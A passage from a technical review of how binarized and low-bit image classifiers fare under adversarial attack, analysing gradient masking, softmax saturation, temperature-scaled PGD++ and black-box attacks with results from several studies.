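(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where the sum runs over the weight matrices W, I is the identity matrix and β here sets the strength of the penalty. A matrix with WᵀW = I preserves distances, so the penalty pushes each layer towards a factor of 1.

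The penalty limits how much a perturbation grows between roundings, but not how much it grows in the rounding itself. A step function has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two values on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still round to values a full level apart. The penalty therefore makes amplification less likely but doesn't guarantee a bound on it for the rounded network.

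Under FGSM at 8 pixel steps, the penalty raised the full-precision network's accuracy from 39.3 to 49.1 percent and that of the network with one-bit activations from 9.0 to 51.3 percent. With the penalty, the one-bit network is therefore 12 points more accurate than the ordinary full-precision network, but most of that gain comes from the penalty, and one-bit rounding adds only about two points. Both networks keep full-precision weights, so this is only indirect evidence about BNNs.

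The gain is much smaller under PGD. With a stronger penalty and one-bit activations, accuracy at a budget of 8 was 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary network. At a budget of 2, it was 62 percent compared with 56 percent. We would expect this pattern if rounding absorbs only small changes, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rounding from that of the penalty.

Lin and colleagues also attacked with adversarial examples made on a separate network. These did less damage than direct PGD, so this check shows no sign of gradient masking. They say their method consistently improved robustness to transferred attacks too, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this for networks without adversarial training. Transferred PGD examples at a budget of 8 left the ordinary network with 64 percent accuracy and the defended one with 50 percent.

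Later studies report a similar dependence on the size of the attack. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that quantization alone resists weak attacks, and that using fewer bits helps against them. *David and Goliath* (2024) finds that rounding can reduce small perturbations and amplify large ones, although the binary networks it tested seemed less sensitive to this effect than the 8-bit and 16-bit ones.

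Bernhard and colleagues use absorption to explain why adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks of different precision. The target network can round the original and perturbed values to the same number, which removes the perturbation. But such an example was made for another network's thresholds. An attacker working directly on the rounded network may find a perturbation of the same size that does cross its thresholds, so poor transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

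### Large scores and the softmax

FGSM and PGD normally follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. If a₁ to a_K are the output scores, the softmax turns them into probabilities pⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σ exp(aₖ), and the loss is

L = −log p_true = −a_true + log(exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

Differentiating with respect to aⱼ gives pⱼ for a wrong class and p_true − 1 for the correct one. If y is the label written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, these derivatives together are p − y. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image:

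∇ₓL = (p − y)ᵀ J

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel. Gupta and Ajanthan call p − y the error signal. If the error signal is zero, the gradient is zero too, however strongly the scores depend on the pixels.

Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one scores 40 above each of the others. Then p_true = 1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁴⁰), and 1 − p_true is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p_true to exactly 1, which makes the correct class's entry in the error signal 0.

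The other nine entries are still nonzero at this point. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard software computes the correct class's entry by subtracting 1 from a number close to 1, but computes the others directly. The paper measures the correct class's lead over all the others combined, which here is 40 − log 9, or 37.8. The correct class's entry becomes zero beyond a lead of about 16.6 in single precision and 36.7 in double precision. The other entries, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ each in the example, stay nonzero up to a lead of about 88. The paper studies the effect on training, but an attacker computes the same quantities.

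The gradient in this example is therefore tiny and also wrong. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rewrite the exact gradient in terms of differences between scores, which in its simplest form is

∇ₓL = Σ pⱼ · ∇ₓ(aⱼ − a_true)

with the sum over the wrong classes. Each term raises a wrong class relative to the correct one. When the correct class's entry rounds to zero, a_true drops out of the formula. The attack then raises the wrong classes' scores even where the same pixel change raises the correct class's score more.

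FGSM and the standard form of PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁸ moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1. The missing term weakens these attacks, and so do pixels whose gradient becomes exactly zero, because the attacks don't move them.

To estimate how often gradient entries are zero, Gupta and Ajanthan measured the length of the vector of gradient signs on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The length is about 55.4 when all 3,072 entries are nonzero. Their full-precision network reached that value, while a weight-binarized network averaged 43.9. Between 21 and 37 percent of the binarized network's entries were therefore zero, depending on how the zeros were distributed among the images.

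Binary weights without a scaling factor make such leads likely. Multiplying scores by four, roughly the increase that Galloway and colleagues measured, turns a lead of 10 into a lead of 40. At a lead of 10, 1 − p_true is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is large enough to compute in single precision.

Score size may also explain an apparent contradiction between two studies of weight-binarized networks. Bernhard and colleagues found that binary weights gave no protection. Gupta and Ajanthan's weight-binarized ResNet-18 kept 27 percent accuracy under PGD with one random start, while the full-precision version kept none. Neither network rounds its activations, so absorption can't explain the difference. But Bernhard and colleagues left the last layer in full precision and found that the scores varied by almost exactly the same amount as in the full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every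 layer, and their network's Jacobian stretched a change by an average factor of 35, compared with 8 in full precision.

Full-precision networks can also saturate. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant alone made the attack much more effective.

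### Why the multiplier can be too small

Multiplying all scores by a positive number β, known as temperature scaling, keeps their order, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The gradient becomes

∇ₓL = β · (p(β) − y)ᵀ J

where p(β) is the softmax of the scaled scores. In the ten-class example, β = 0.1 reduces the lead from 40 to 4 and raises 1 − p_true to 0.14. The last column below shows how much of the Jacobian gets through to the gradient.

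| Multiplier β | Lead after scaling | 1 − p_true | β × (1 − p_true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

As β falls, the error signal levels off near its maximum while the factor β that multiplies it keeps shrinking, so the gradient first grows and then shrinks. Gupta and Ajanthan plot the same pattern for a real image, and at the smallest β every entry of the gradient is zero.

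An attack that uses only the gradient's signs becomes less effective well before that, because a small β also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct one by 4 and eight others trail by 8. With β = 1, the nearest rival has 87 percent of the wrong classes' total probability, so the attack concentrates on it. With β = 0.1, its share is 16 percent, and as β approaches zero it falls to one ninth. The attacker then uses most of the perturbation budget to raise classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one.

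This probably explains a result on adversarially trained networks, which already had much larger error signals. When Gupta and Ajanthan fixed β at 0.1 on a full-precision network trained this way, PGD became weaker, and accuracy under attack rose from 48.7 to 61.3 percent. They therefore choose β from the network's derivatives.

### The slope of a different function

Temperature scaling corrects the error signal but only multiplies the Jacobian by a constant. In a fully binarized network, the Jacobian comes from the surrogate derivative and may itself be misleading. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) compares a real BNN with the approximation whose gradient FGSM uses, in which a ramp replaces each sign function.

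Khalil and colleagues plotted a BNN and its approximation while varying a single input over a small range. The network had three hidden layers of 30 neurons and two output classes. The relative scores of the two classes differed significantly between the true network and the approximation. They conclude that the approximation can behave "arbitrarily differently", and that its slope was of little use for changing that input. The plot covers only one small network and one input, so it shows that the mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

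The straight-through estimator uses the ramps only in the backward pass, so it generally computes the gradient of neither the true network nor the one built from ramps.

A score made from three neurons shows how the surrogate can point the wrong way:

s(x) = sign(x − 0.05) − sign(x + 0.9) − sign(x − 0.8)

Suppose an attacker at x = 0 has a budget of 0.1 and wants to raise s. All three sums lie between −1 and 1, so the surrogate gives each neuron a slope of 1 and the score a slope of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The attacker therefore moves left to −0.1, where no neuron flips and s stays at −1. Moving right to 0.1 would have flipped the first neuron and raised s to +1. The surrogate failed because it gave the other two neurons, whose thresholds of −0.9 and 0.8 were far outside the budget, as much weight as the first.

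The same surrogate can still be good enough for training, which takes many thousands of steps, averages the gradient over many images, and accumulates small updates until a weight flips. A neuron whose sum is 0.8 from its threshold for one image may be close to it for another, or after further updates, so it makes sense to include that neuron in the gradient. An attacker has one image, a fixed budget and perhaps twenty steps, and needs to know which neurons can flip now. If the surrogate works badly for training a particular design, the network learns poorly and nobody uses it, but nothing in training selects for surrogate gradients that are accurate with respect to the pixels.

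Galloway and colleagues' logical-AND networks show this gap between training and attack, since they learned a reasonable boundary but had a jagged input derivative. Making only the middle of the three hidden layers binary was enough to spoil the derivative. With two neurons in each of the first two layers, the derivative's shape kept changing during training. With four, it was nearly flat apart from two regions. An attacker using it to choose which input to change would get poor directions from those two regions and could then do little better than guess.

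On real images, Bernhard and colleagues found another sign of the mismatch. Against their fully binarized CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which used the surrogate, needed changes averaging 0.78 in length. ZOO, which estimates slopes from the real outputs, failed on most images, but its successful changes averaged only 0.10. They infer that ZOO estimated the gradient better around those images. That is plausible, but the two averages cover different images. ZOO may have succeeded mainly on images that were already close to being misclassified, which would need only small changes under any attack.

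Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements also suggest that saturation doesn't fully explain why fully binarized networks keep some accuracy under PGD. Their fully binarized ResNet-18 had no zero entries in its gradient, and its average error signal was about the same size as in full precision (0.0095 against 0.0091). PGD left it with 8.6 percent accuracy, while the full-precision network fell to zero. However, the averages could be this close even if a minority of images were badly saturated, and a minority would be enough to account for the 8.6 percent.

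The straight-through estimator eliminates the zero derivative, but in the three-neuron example its surrogate gradient is nonzero and points away from the adversarial example. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' statement that the estimator "eliminates the obfuscated gradient problem".

### Telling real absorption from a bad gradient

Only absorption predicts real robustness. Saturation and the surrogate mismatch make adversarial examples harder to find without removing any. Temperature scaling can test for saturation because it changes no predictions and so can't change the true robustness of any image. If accuracy under attack falls when the attacker rescales the scores, the lost accuracy did not reflect real robustness.

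If a network stays accurate after the attack's gradient is rescaled, the surrogate gradient could still be the reason. Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge that rescaling can't recover the gradient in a direction where the Jacobian is zero. The next test is an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient and stays within the same budget, such as SPSA or a transferred attack. If it succeeds where the rescaled gradient attack failed, the surrogate gradient was misleading.

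A comparison by Lin and colleagues shows how much such a test can reveal. They trained three networks on PGD examples, one in full precision and two with 2-bit activations. Before rounding, one of the 2-bit networks passed its activations through tanh, which flattens smoothly at both ends, and the other used ReLU6, which cuts activations off at 0 and 6. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

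| | Full precision | 2-bit, tanh | 2-bit, ReLU6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 83.5 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
| Direct PGD | 50.5 | 71.0 | 48.9 |
| Transferred PGD | 65.6 | 61.6 | 59.4 |

Under direct PGD, the tanh network seemed 20 points more robust than the full-precision one. Under transferred PGD, it was four points less accurate than the full-precision network, and the transferred attack lowered its accuracy more than the direct attack did. The ReLU6 network used the same number of bits and showed neither effect, so Lin and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness mainly to tanh, whose slope is almost zero for large positive or negative inputs.

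Real absorption should hold against any attack within the budget and weaken as a larger budget lets attacks push more neurons across their thresholds. Confirming it takes a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction; failed attacks, even gradient-free ones, aren't enough. Coutinho and colleagues get such a proof by counting thresholds, but in a BNN with several layers the proof has to track how every possible flip affects the output.

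## Experiments that repair the gradient and repeat the attack

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive constant doesn't change its predictions, so an attacker can choose whichever constant gives the best gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already suggested this against defensive distillation, where the attacker only has to divide the scores by the temperature used in training. A binarized network has no such known constant. Gupta and Ajanthan worked out two ways to estimate one and added them to the standard attacks, calling the modified versions FGSM++ and PGD++.

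They first measured how binarized networks do under ordinary PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8 pixel steps and 20 iterations. They trained the weight-binarized networks with a mirror descent method, which keeps the weights continuous during training and gradually forces them to −1 and +1. They trained the fully binarized networks with the straight-through estimator. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, two standard image classifiers.

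| | Unchanged images | PGD, 1 random start | PGD, 20 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18 | 26.98 | 17.91 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67 | 8.57 | 1.94 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53 | 47.32 | 38.49 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69 | 78.01 | 59.26 |

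The measured gains in robustness are large, and ordinary accuracy falls by at most seven points. But of the two kinds of binarized network, the one with binary activations is less accurate under attack in ResNet-18 and much more accurate in VGG-16. This is hard to explain if binary activations protect a network by rounding away small changes.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gupta and Ajanthan also compared several training methods for binarizing the weights of ResNet-18. Networks trained with three of these methods kept 22.5, 27.0 and 33.0 percent accuracy under PGD, and their Jacobians stretched a change in the input by average factors of 23, 35 and 45, respectively. The networks whose scores reacted most strongly to the pixels therefore looked the most robust. Saturation predicts this pattern because a larger stretch tends to go with larger scores, though three networks are weak evidence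 of a trend.

### The masking checks

Two of Gupta and Ajanthan's three checks pointed to gradient masking. Extra iterations didn't make PGD more effective, and adversarial examples transferred from a full-precision network lowered accuracy more than PGD itself did, on both ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

The third check, a larger perturbation budget, found nothing, which they attribute to PGD's random first step. A larger budget makes that step larger, and a large enough random step can cause an error before the attack uses any gradient. This explanation is plausible, but they could have tested it directly by repeating the check without the random start. It also fits poorly with their appendix, where they write that increasing the radius did not help the original attacks.

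They also tried many step sizes for PGD on ResNet-18. Tuning sometimes lowered the binarized networks' accuracy slightly, but never to zero. Short steps may partly explain why Bernhard and colleagues' iterative attack failed, but they can't explain these results.

### Choosing the multiplier from the Jacobian

According to Gupta and Ajanthan, a gradient is informative only if the error signal, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, stays above some minimum size. The Jacobian must also pass that signal back to the pixels without shrinking or inflating it much. They measure this by the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which it stretches changes along a set of perpendicular directions. A ten-class network has ten singular values for each image, and ideally all would be close to 1.

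Their first rule, Network Jacobian Scaling, starts by setting the average singular value to 1. For M images and d classes, with μⱼ(Jᵢ) the j-th singular value for image i, the multiplier is

β₁ = M · d / Σᵢ Σⱼ μⱼ(Jᵢ)

which is one divided by the average. They estimate it once per network from 100 test images. The average is 35.3 for the weight-binarized ResNet-18, which gives β₁ = 0.028, and 8.1 for the full-precision version, which gives 0.12. For the fully binarized network it is 1.11, so β₁ is 0.90 and this step changes almost nothing.

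The error signal may still be tiny after that, so at every iteration the attack computes the probability of the correct class from the scaled scores. If it is within ρ = 0.01 of 1, the attack applies a second multiplier. Let γ be the gap between the highest and the lowest of the scores to be scaled. No class trails the correct one by more than γ, so

p_true ≤ 1 / (1 + (d − 1) · exp(−βγ))

Requiring the right-hand side to be less than 1 − ρ and solving for β gives

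β < (1/γ) · log((d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ)

For ten classes and ρ = 0.01, the logarithm is 6.79, so the condition limits the spread of the scaled scores to at most 6.79. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it is based on the case where every wrong class trails by the full spread. When some classes are closer, the error signal is larger than the minimum.

In the earlier example, an image's correct class leads all nine others by 40. In the weight-binarized network, β₁ cuts that lead to 1.1, which raises 1 − p_true from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.74, so the second multiplier isn't needed. In the fully binarized network, β₁ only cuts the lead to 36, where 1 − p_true is still far below 0.01, so nearly all of the reduction in the lead comes from the second multiplier of 0.19.

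Gupta and Ajanthan justify using a single constant for a whole network by a property of ReLU, the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so apart from the biases, one constant at the end is equivalent to a scaling factor in every layer. This argument applies to the weight-binarized networks but not the fully binarized ones, because sign(cr) equals sign(r) for every positive c. A constant applied before a sign function doesn't change the output, but it changes which neurons pass the surrogate's cut-off. Rescaling the final scores doesn't change which neurons pass, so it can't correct any error in the surrogate's direction.

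### Choosing it from the Hessian

The minimum ρ in the first rule is picked by hand. The second rule, Hessian Norm Scaling, avoids this by choosing, for each image, the β that maximizes the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and it describes how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta and Ajanthan reason that if a tiny change to a pixel noticeably alters the gradient, the change must have reached the output and the gradient signal must have travelled back to the input.

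In a ReLU network the scores are piecewise linear in the pixels, so the Jacobian is constant around almost every image. The Hessian then reduces to

β² · Jᵀ S J

where S holds the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scaled scores. When β is large, the softmax saturates and S goes to zero. When β is small, the factor β² goes to zero. The norm therefore peaks somewhere in between. With two classes it is proportional to β²p(1 − p), which is greatest when the scaled lead is about 2.4, so the rule brings every image to that lead whether the original one was 4 or 400.

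The attack finds the peak by grid search over 100 equal intervals. For ten classes, the grid covers scaled gaps between the top two classes from 0.1 to 168. J doesn't depend on β, so the attack computes J only once per image. It also keeps the chosen β for all later iterations. The reasoning behind the rule assumes a network without randomness or non-differentiable parts. Fully binarized networks don't meet that assumption, so for them the rule is a heuristic that must be judged by its results.

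Neither rule takes much computing time. On one graphics card, FGSM took 0.0149 seconds per image on its own, 0.0160 with the Jacobian rule and 0.0932 with the Hessian rule. An attack of 20 iterations runs the grid search only once, so the Hessian rule would increase its running time by roughly a quarter.

### The attacks after rescaling

On CIFAR-10, Gupta and Ajanthan tested five weight-binarized networks, which kept between 9.11 and 47.32 percent accuracy under ordinary PGD. With either rule, PGD++ reduced all five to 0.00 percent using the same budget and number of iterations, and a single random start. The table shows results for the fully binarized networks on CIFAR-10 and the weight-binarized ones on CIFAR-100.

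| | PGD | PGD++, Jacobian rule | PGD++, Hessian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10, binary weights and activations* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 8.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | 78.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| *CIFAR-100, binary weights* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 8.23 | 2.45 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 17.44 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.71 | 2.33 | 2.73 |
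| DenseNet-121 | 8.87 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Every column attacks the same network, which makes the same prediction for any given input. The fully binarized VGG-16 therefore had negligible robustness at this budget, even though 59 percent of its predictions had survived PGD with twenty random starts. The fully binarized ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 kept less than 1 percent even under ordinary PGD, so VGG-16 was the only fully binarized network to show a large effect.

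The CIFAR-100 attacks were milder, with a budget of 4 pixel steps and ten iterations. They left up to 2.73 percent accuracy, whereas PGD++ left the full-precision ResNet-50 with none. This difference does not establish robustness, because a remainder of this size can come entirely from a poorly chosen multiplier. On ResNet-18, the Jacobian rule left 2.45 percent accuracy and the Hessian rule left none. Gupta and Ajanthan had no fully binarized network for CIFAR-100.

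The two kinds of binarized network differ more clearly under a single-step attack. FGSM++ reduced the accuracy of the weight-binarized CIFAR-10 networks to between 2.5 and 6.4 percent, about as low as the 5 to 10 percent of the full-precision networks. The fully binarized networks kept 15 to 27 percent. Once the scores are rescaled, the gradient of a weight-binarized network is as useful to an attacker as that of a full-precision network. The gradient of a fully binarized network seems to point in a worse direction, as expected from a surrogate derivative, but it is good enough for an attack that recomputes it twenty times.

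Gupta and Ajanthan also ran the version of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the change. This attack steps along the gradient itself rather than its signs, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁸ produces practically no step. The weight-binarized ResNet-18 kept 55.68 percent accuracy under the original attack and 0.05 percent after rescaling. The same fault can make full-precision networks look more robust than they are. In the paper's earlier version, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 45.18 percent until the Hessian rule cut that to 0.05, but in the published version the same kind of network kept only 1.12 percent before any rescaling. The highest accuracy remaining on CIFAR-10 after rescaling was also under this attack, where the fully binarized ResNet-50 kept 6.68 percent with one rule and 8.77 with the other. "Near-perfect success" is therefore a somewhat generous description of this attack, though it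 is fair for the pixel-bounded ones.

### Other attacks on the same networks

If saturated scores are the problem, a loss that ignores the size of the scores should also solve it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* had proposed such a loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the scores a sorted from highest to lowest as a₍₁₎, a₍₂₎, a₍₃₎ and so on, and a_true for the correct class,

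DLR = −(a_true − max a_wrong) / (a₍₁₎ − a₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels. The same paper introduced Auto-PGD, which removes the need to tune PGD's step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget. When fewer than three quarters of recent steps have increased the loss, or when progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

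Gupta and Ajanthan compared both with PGD++ and added Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the budget of 8.

| | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 0.00 | 26.98 | 8.57 |
| PGD, DLR loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.57 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.32 |
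| Square Attack | 0.55 | 0.41 | 21.45 |
| PGD++, Jacobian rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Changing only the loss lowered the weight-binarized network's accuracy under PGD from 26.98 percent to zero, and a random search that uses no gradients lowered its accuracy to 0.41 percent. Neither method uses Gupta and Ajanthan's theory or their multipliers, so these results are good independent confirmation of their finding for this network.

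The results for the fully binarized ResNet-18 are less clear-cut. The DLR loss removed only about half of its remaining accuracy, and Square Attack did worse than ordinary PGD. An evaluator who compared only PGD and Square Attack would have concluded that the gradients were fine, because the white-box attack beat the black-box one. The same comparison on VGG-16 leads to the opposite conclusion, since Square Attack left the fully binarized network at 16.67 percent accuracy and PGD left it at 78.01. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left it at 0.38 percent. Auto-PGD uses the same kind of surrogate gradient as PGD, so the surrogate was evidently good enough, and the 78 percent came from the cross-entropy loss. On the weight-binarized VGG-16, however, Auto-PGD left 8.23 percent, while Square Attack left 1.98 and PGD++ left zero.

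They also tried two slower attacks on the fully binarized networks. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, left 18.92 percent accuracy on ResNet-18 and 12.12 percent on VGG-16. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the class boundary back towards the original image. It left 0.81 and 0.10 percent, close to the PGD++ results, but took several hours.

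Gupta and Ajanthan found that masked gradients also inflate the CLEVER score, which uses gradients to estimate how much an image can be changed before the network misclassifies it. Rescaling with the Jacobian rule lowered the score of the weight-binarized ResNet-18 from 0.86 to 0.41, and that of the fully binarized one from 0.72 to 0.31. Setting β to 0.01 without any calculation raised the second score to 3.16, so careless rescaling can make a network look more robust than no rescaling does.

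### Whether zero gradients explain the results

Pixel-bounded PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so Gupta and Ajanthan infer that PGD++ succeeds because rescaling makes some zero entries nonzero. This inference can be checked against their measurements of the sign vector's Euclidean length, which is about 55.4 when no entry is zero.

| ResNet-18 | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
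|---|---|---|---|
| Length of sign vector before scaling | 55.5 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Length after scaling, either rule | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Error signal before scaling | 0.0091 | 0.0062 | 0.0095 |
| Error signal, Jacobian rule | 0.466 | 0.537 | 0.120 |
| Error signal, Hessian rule | 0.148 | 0.207 | 0.244 |

(The printed 55.5 is slightly above the possible maximum, presumably because of a small numerical error.)

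The inference holds for the weight-binarized network, where rescaling restored the missing entries and accuracy fell from 26.98 percent to zero. Gupta and Ajanthan showed the connection more directly by dropping the Jacobian step and using only the bound on the error signal, varying its minimum allowed size, ρ. As ρ increased, accuracy fell from 9.61 percent at 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.04 percent at 10⁻⁹ and zero at 10⁻⁵.

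Exact zeros in the gradient can't explain the result for the fully binarized network. Its gradients had essentially no zero entries before scaling, yet PGD++ lowered its accuracy under attack from 8.57 percent to 0.03 percent. With even one all-zero gradient per hundred images, the average length would have been at most 54.9. The measurements come from the starting images, not later points in the attack, but an attack that raises the loss usually moves away from saturation.

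Poor scaling of the Jacobian doesn't explain it either. Its average singular value was initially 1.11, close to the ideal of 1. Both rules moved it further from 1, to 0.22 with the Jacobian rule and 4.65 with the Hessian rule, yet both attacks succeeded. This also counts against Gupta and Ajanthan's general statement that their rules help by bringing this average closer to 1.

Wrong signs in the gradient are a better candidate explanation. At leads between about 17 and 88, rounding removes the correct class's term from the gradient without creating any zeros, and a minority of such images could account for the 8.57 percent. Yu and colleagues describe such rounding errors as a general reason why PGD overestimates robustness. The fully binarized network's accuracy was already down to 0.15 percent with the Jacobian rule and ρ lowered to 10⁻⁵, which supports this explanation because lowering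 ρ mostly affects images with extremely confident predictions.

Rounding may not be the only cause, because the DLR loss avoids it and still left 4.57 percent. Rescaling also spreads the attack over more of the wrong classes. That can help if the surrogate derivative is misleading for the closest rival class, because some of the other classes may have better directions. The DLR loss uses only the top few scores, so it can't spread the attack in this way. Nobody seems to have measured the gradient's signs before and after rescaling on the images that survived PGD, which would show how much each effect contributes.

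### Where rescaling has nothing to repair

Rescaling can't repair singular values that are exactly zero, but Gupta and Ajanthan report that this limit didn't matter in practice, since PGD++ broke nearly every network they tried. This near-complete success shows that zero singular values weren't protecting those networks, though it provides little evidence about other designs.

The other exception is ImageNet. Networks with every layer binarized do poorly there, so designers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the layers between. Gupta and Ajanthan found no sign of gradient masking in such networks. Ordinary FGSM and PGD broke them completely, and the rescaled attacks did equally well. Their main text gives no accuracies for these runs, but two other studies agree with the finding. Galloway and colleagues found that a scaling factor removed the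 robustness advantage under FGSM, and Bernhard and colleagues' weight-binarized networks, which had a full-precision last layer, showed no advantage. For weight-binarized networks, the apparent robustness seems to depend on leaving out the scaling that most practical designs include.

Gupta and Ajanthan released their code and trained networks in the *attack bnn* repository, so repeating the experiments should be easy. No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of PGD++ on binarized networks in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work tests parts of the explanation on other kinds of network.

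*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary image classifiers trained on marks from voting ballots. These networks often assigned all their confidence to one of two classes, and the gradient was lost to floating-point rounding in standard software. The attack was repaired with a modified DLR loss, because the original needs a third-highest score, which a two-class network doesn't have. Extreme confidence can therefore cause this kind of masking even without one-bit weights.

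An earlier attack divided the scores by the lead over the nearest rival, which brings every lead to 1, a value chosen by trial. Yu and colleagues instead derive the multiplier β that minimizes the worst-case relative error from rounding. Until the attack succeeds, this means maximizing β(1 − p_true). In the ten-class example with a lead of 40, the best β by this criterion is about 0.05, which leaves a lead of about 2. The resulting attack was stronger than ones using cross-entropy, DLR or the earlier rule on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Gupta and Ajanthan's Hessian rule gives a similar lead, though it is derived differently.

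Some low-precision networks show no gradient masking. In *AERIAL* (2026), an evaluation of classifiers for brain recordings, an 8-bit network kept 22.57 percent accuracy under direct PGD and 22.78 percent under adversarial examples made on its full-precision counterpart. When training included the rounding, the two versions' gradients pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Bernhard and colleagues had found nearly orthogonal gradients when one of the networks was fully binarized. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of security on small devices, describes masking as a general property of heavily quantized networks and attributes it to the zero derivative of rounding. That explanation doesn't cover the weight-binarized networks, which have no rounding between the pixels and the scores. On CIFAR-10, changing one constant still reduced their apparent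 robustness by 9 to 47 points.

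## Attacks without gradients, and comparisons across binary, ternary and low-bit networks

Temperature scaling fixes a saturated softmax but doesn't change the surrogate derivative. A black-box attack avoids both problems, but it still has to search for a harmful change, and some search methods work much worse than others on binarized networks. A failed black-box attack therefore deserves as much suspicion as a failed PGD run.

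### Three kinds of black-box attack

Score-based attacks read the network's class scores or probabilities. SPSA, which Bernhard and colleagues used, draws a random vector v with an entry of −1 or +1 for every pixel value and estimates the gradient of the loss L as

v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

where c is the size of the nudge. It averages many such estimates before it moves.

In a network full of step functions, the size of the nudge matters a great deal. The three-neuron score used earlier to show how the surrogate can mislead an attacker was

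s(x) = sign(x − 0.05) − sign(x + 0.9) − sign(x − 0.8)

At x = 0 the score is −1. Moving right to 0.1 raises it to +1, but the surrogate points left. If an attack nudges x by 0.0001, as ZOO might, the score is −1 on both sides and the estimated slope is zero. With a nudge of 0.1, the score is +1 on the right and −1 on the left, which gives an estimated slope of 10 in the correct direction.

NATTACK searches for a whole distribution of changes. It shifts the centre of a bell curve until most changes drawn from that curve fool the network, so the quantity it improves is an average over random changes. Averaging smooths the steps. If a neuron's sum is r and the noise in it has standard deviation σ, the average output of the sign function is 2Φ(r/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of that average is

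(2/σ) · φ(r/σ)

with φ the height of the standard bell curve. This slope is large for a neuron near its threshold and practically zero for one many σ away. With σ = 0.1, the first neuron in the example contributes a slope of about 7 and the other two contribute almost nothing. NATTACK would thus ignore the two neurons that misled the surrogate.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating gradients. At each step, it changes the pixels in a randomly placed square by as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

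Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original in random steps, keeping each step only if the label is still wrong. The Evolutionary attack works similarly but uses its successful steps to choose the next ones. Both attacks need many queries because each query reveals only whether the label is wrong. In their original form, both are also designed to reduce the Euclidean length of the change, so they are poorly suited to a limit on the largest change to any pixel.

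A transfer attack needs no queries to the target network, because the attacker prepares the examples on a substitute, called the surrogate. One version, SI-NI-FGSM, repeats FGSM with momentum and averages the gradient over rescaled copies of the image, which makes the examples less specific to the surrogate.

### Seven binarization methods under ten attacks

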